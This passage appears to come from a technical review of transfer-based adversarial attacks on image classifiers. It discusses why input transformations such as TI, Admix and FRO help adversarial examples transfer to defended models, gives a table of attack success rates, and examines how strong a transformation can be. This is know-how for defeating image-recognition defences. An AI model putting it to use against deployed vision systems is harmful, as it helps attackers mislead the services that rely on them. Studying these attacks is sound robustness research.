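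The paper's twelve methods do not include DI, TI, SI, Admix or SSA. Noise averaging is the closest to an input transformation, and its proof may also be relevant to Admix. Under the proof's approximation for small noise, averaging raises class probabilities that are below 0.5 and lowers those above it. This makes the probabilities of the wrong classes more balanced, which reduces interactions under the paper's assumptions. Wang and Yin's idea of pushing towards several classes at once suggests that mixing in another image, as Admix does, could have a similar effect.

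For TI, the available evidence is a combined test on Inc-v3ens3:

| Surrogate | Plain attack | Interaction penalty | TI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 9.8% | 29.8% | 22.1% | 34.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.8% | 26.0% | 28.1% | 40.9% |

If TI worked mainly by reducing interactions, the interaction penalty should help much less when added to TI than when used alone. This is partly true for ResNet-34, where the penalty adds 20 points alone and 12 on top of TI. With DenseNet-121, it adds about 12 or 13 points either way, so TI and the penalty probably work differently there.

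The account explains why adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than normal ones, but not why transfer gets worse again as the training budget grows.

### How strong a transformation can be

If a transformation barely changes the image, every copy gives nearly the same gradient, so averaging adds almost nothing. Gradients from a transformation that destroys the object contain little information about the correct label. An intermediate strength should therefore work best, and in experiments it usually does. Admix did best when adding about 20% of another image, BSR with rotations of up to 24°, and object-based diverse input with camera angles of up to 35°.

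The best value for one operation also depends on the attack's other operations. Liu and colleagues varied FRO's maximum tilt with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 30 copies per step. Tilting alone worked well with angles of up to 30°. When they also stretched and squeezed strips of the image, they chose 15° because a larger tilt could distort the image too much. Excessive distortion may also be why SI weakened Li and colleagues' best combination with most surrogates. Tuning each operation separately and then combining them may therefore distort the image too much.

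The limit depends on the surrogate as well, since even DI's small changes can hurt transfer from an adversarially trained one.

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues restrict their argument for balanced predictions to wrong classes that resemble the correct one. They would expect poor transfer if the surrogate gave every class the same probability. A transformed copy can therefore help by making the surrogate spread probability over several plausible wrong labels, but not by making the picture unrecognisable.
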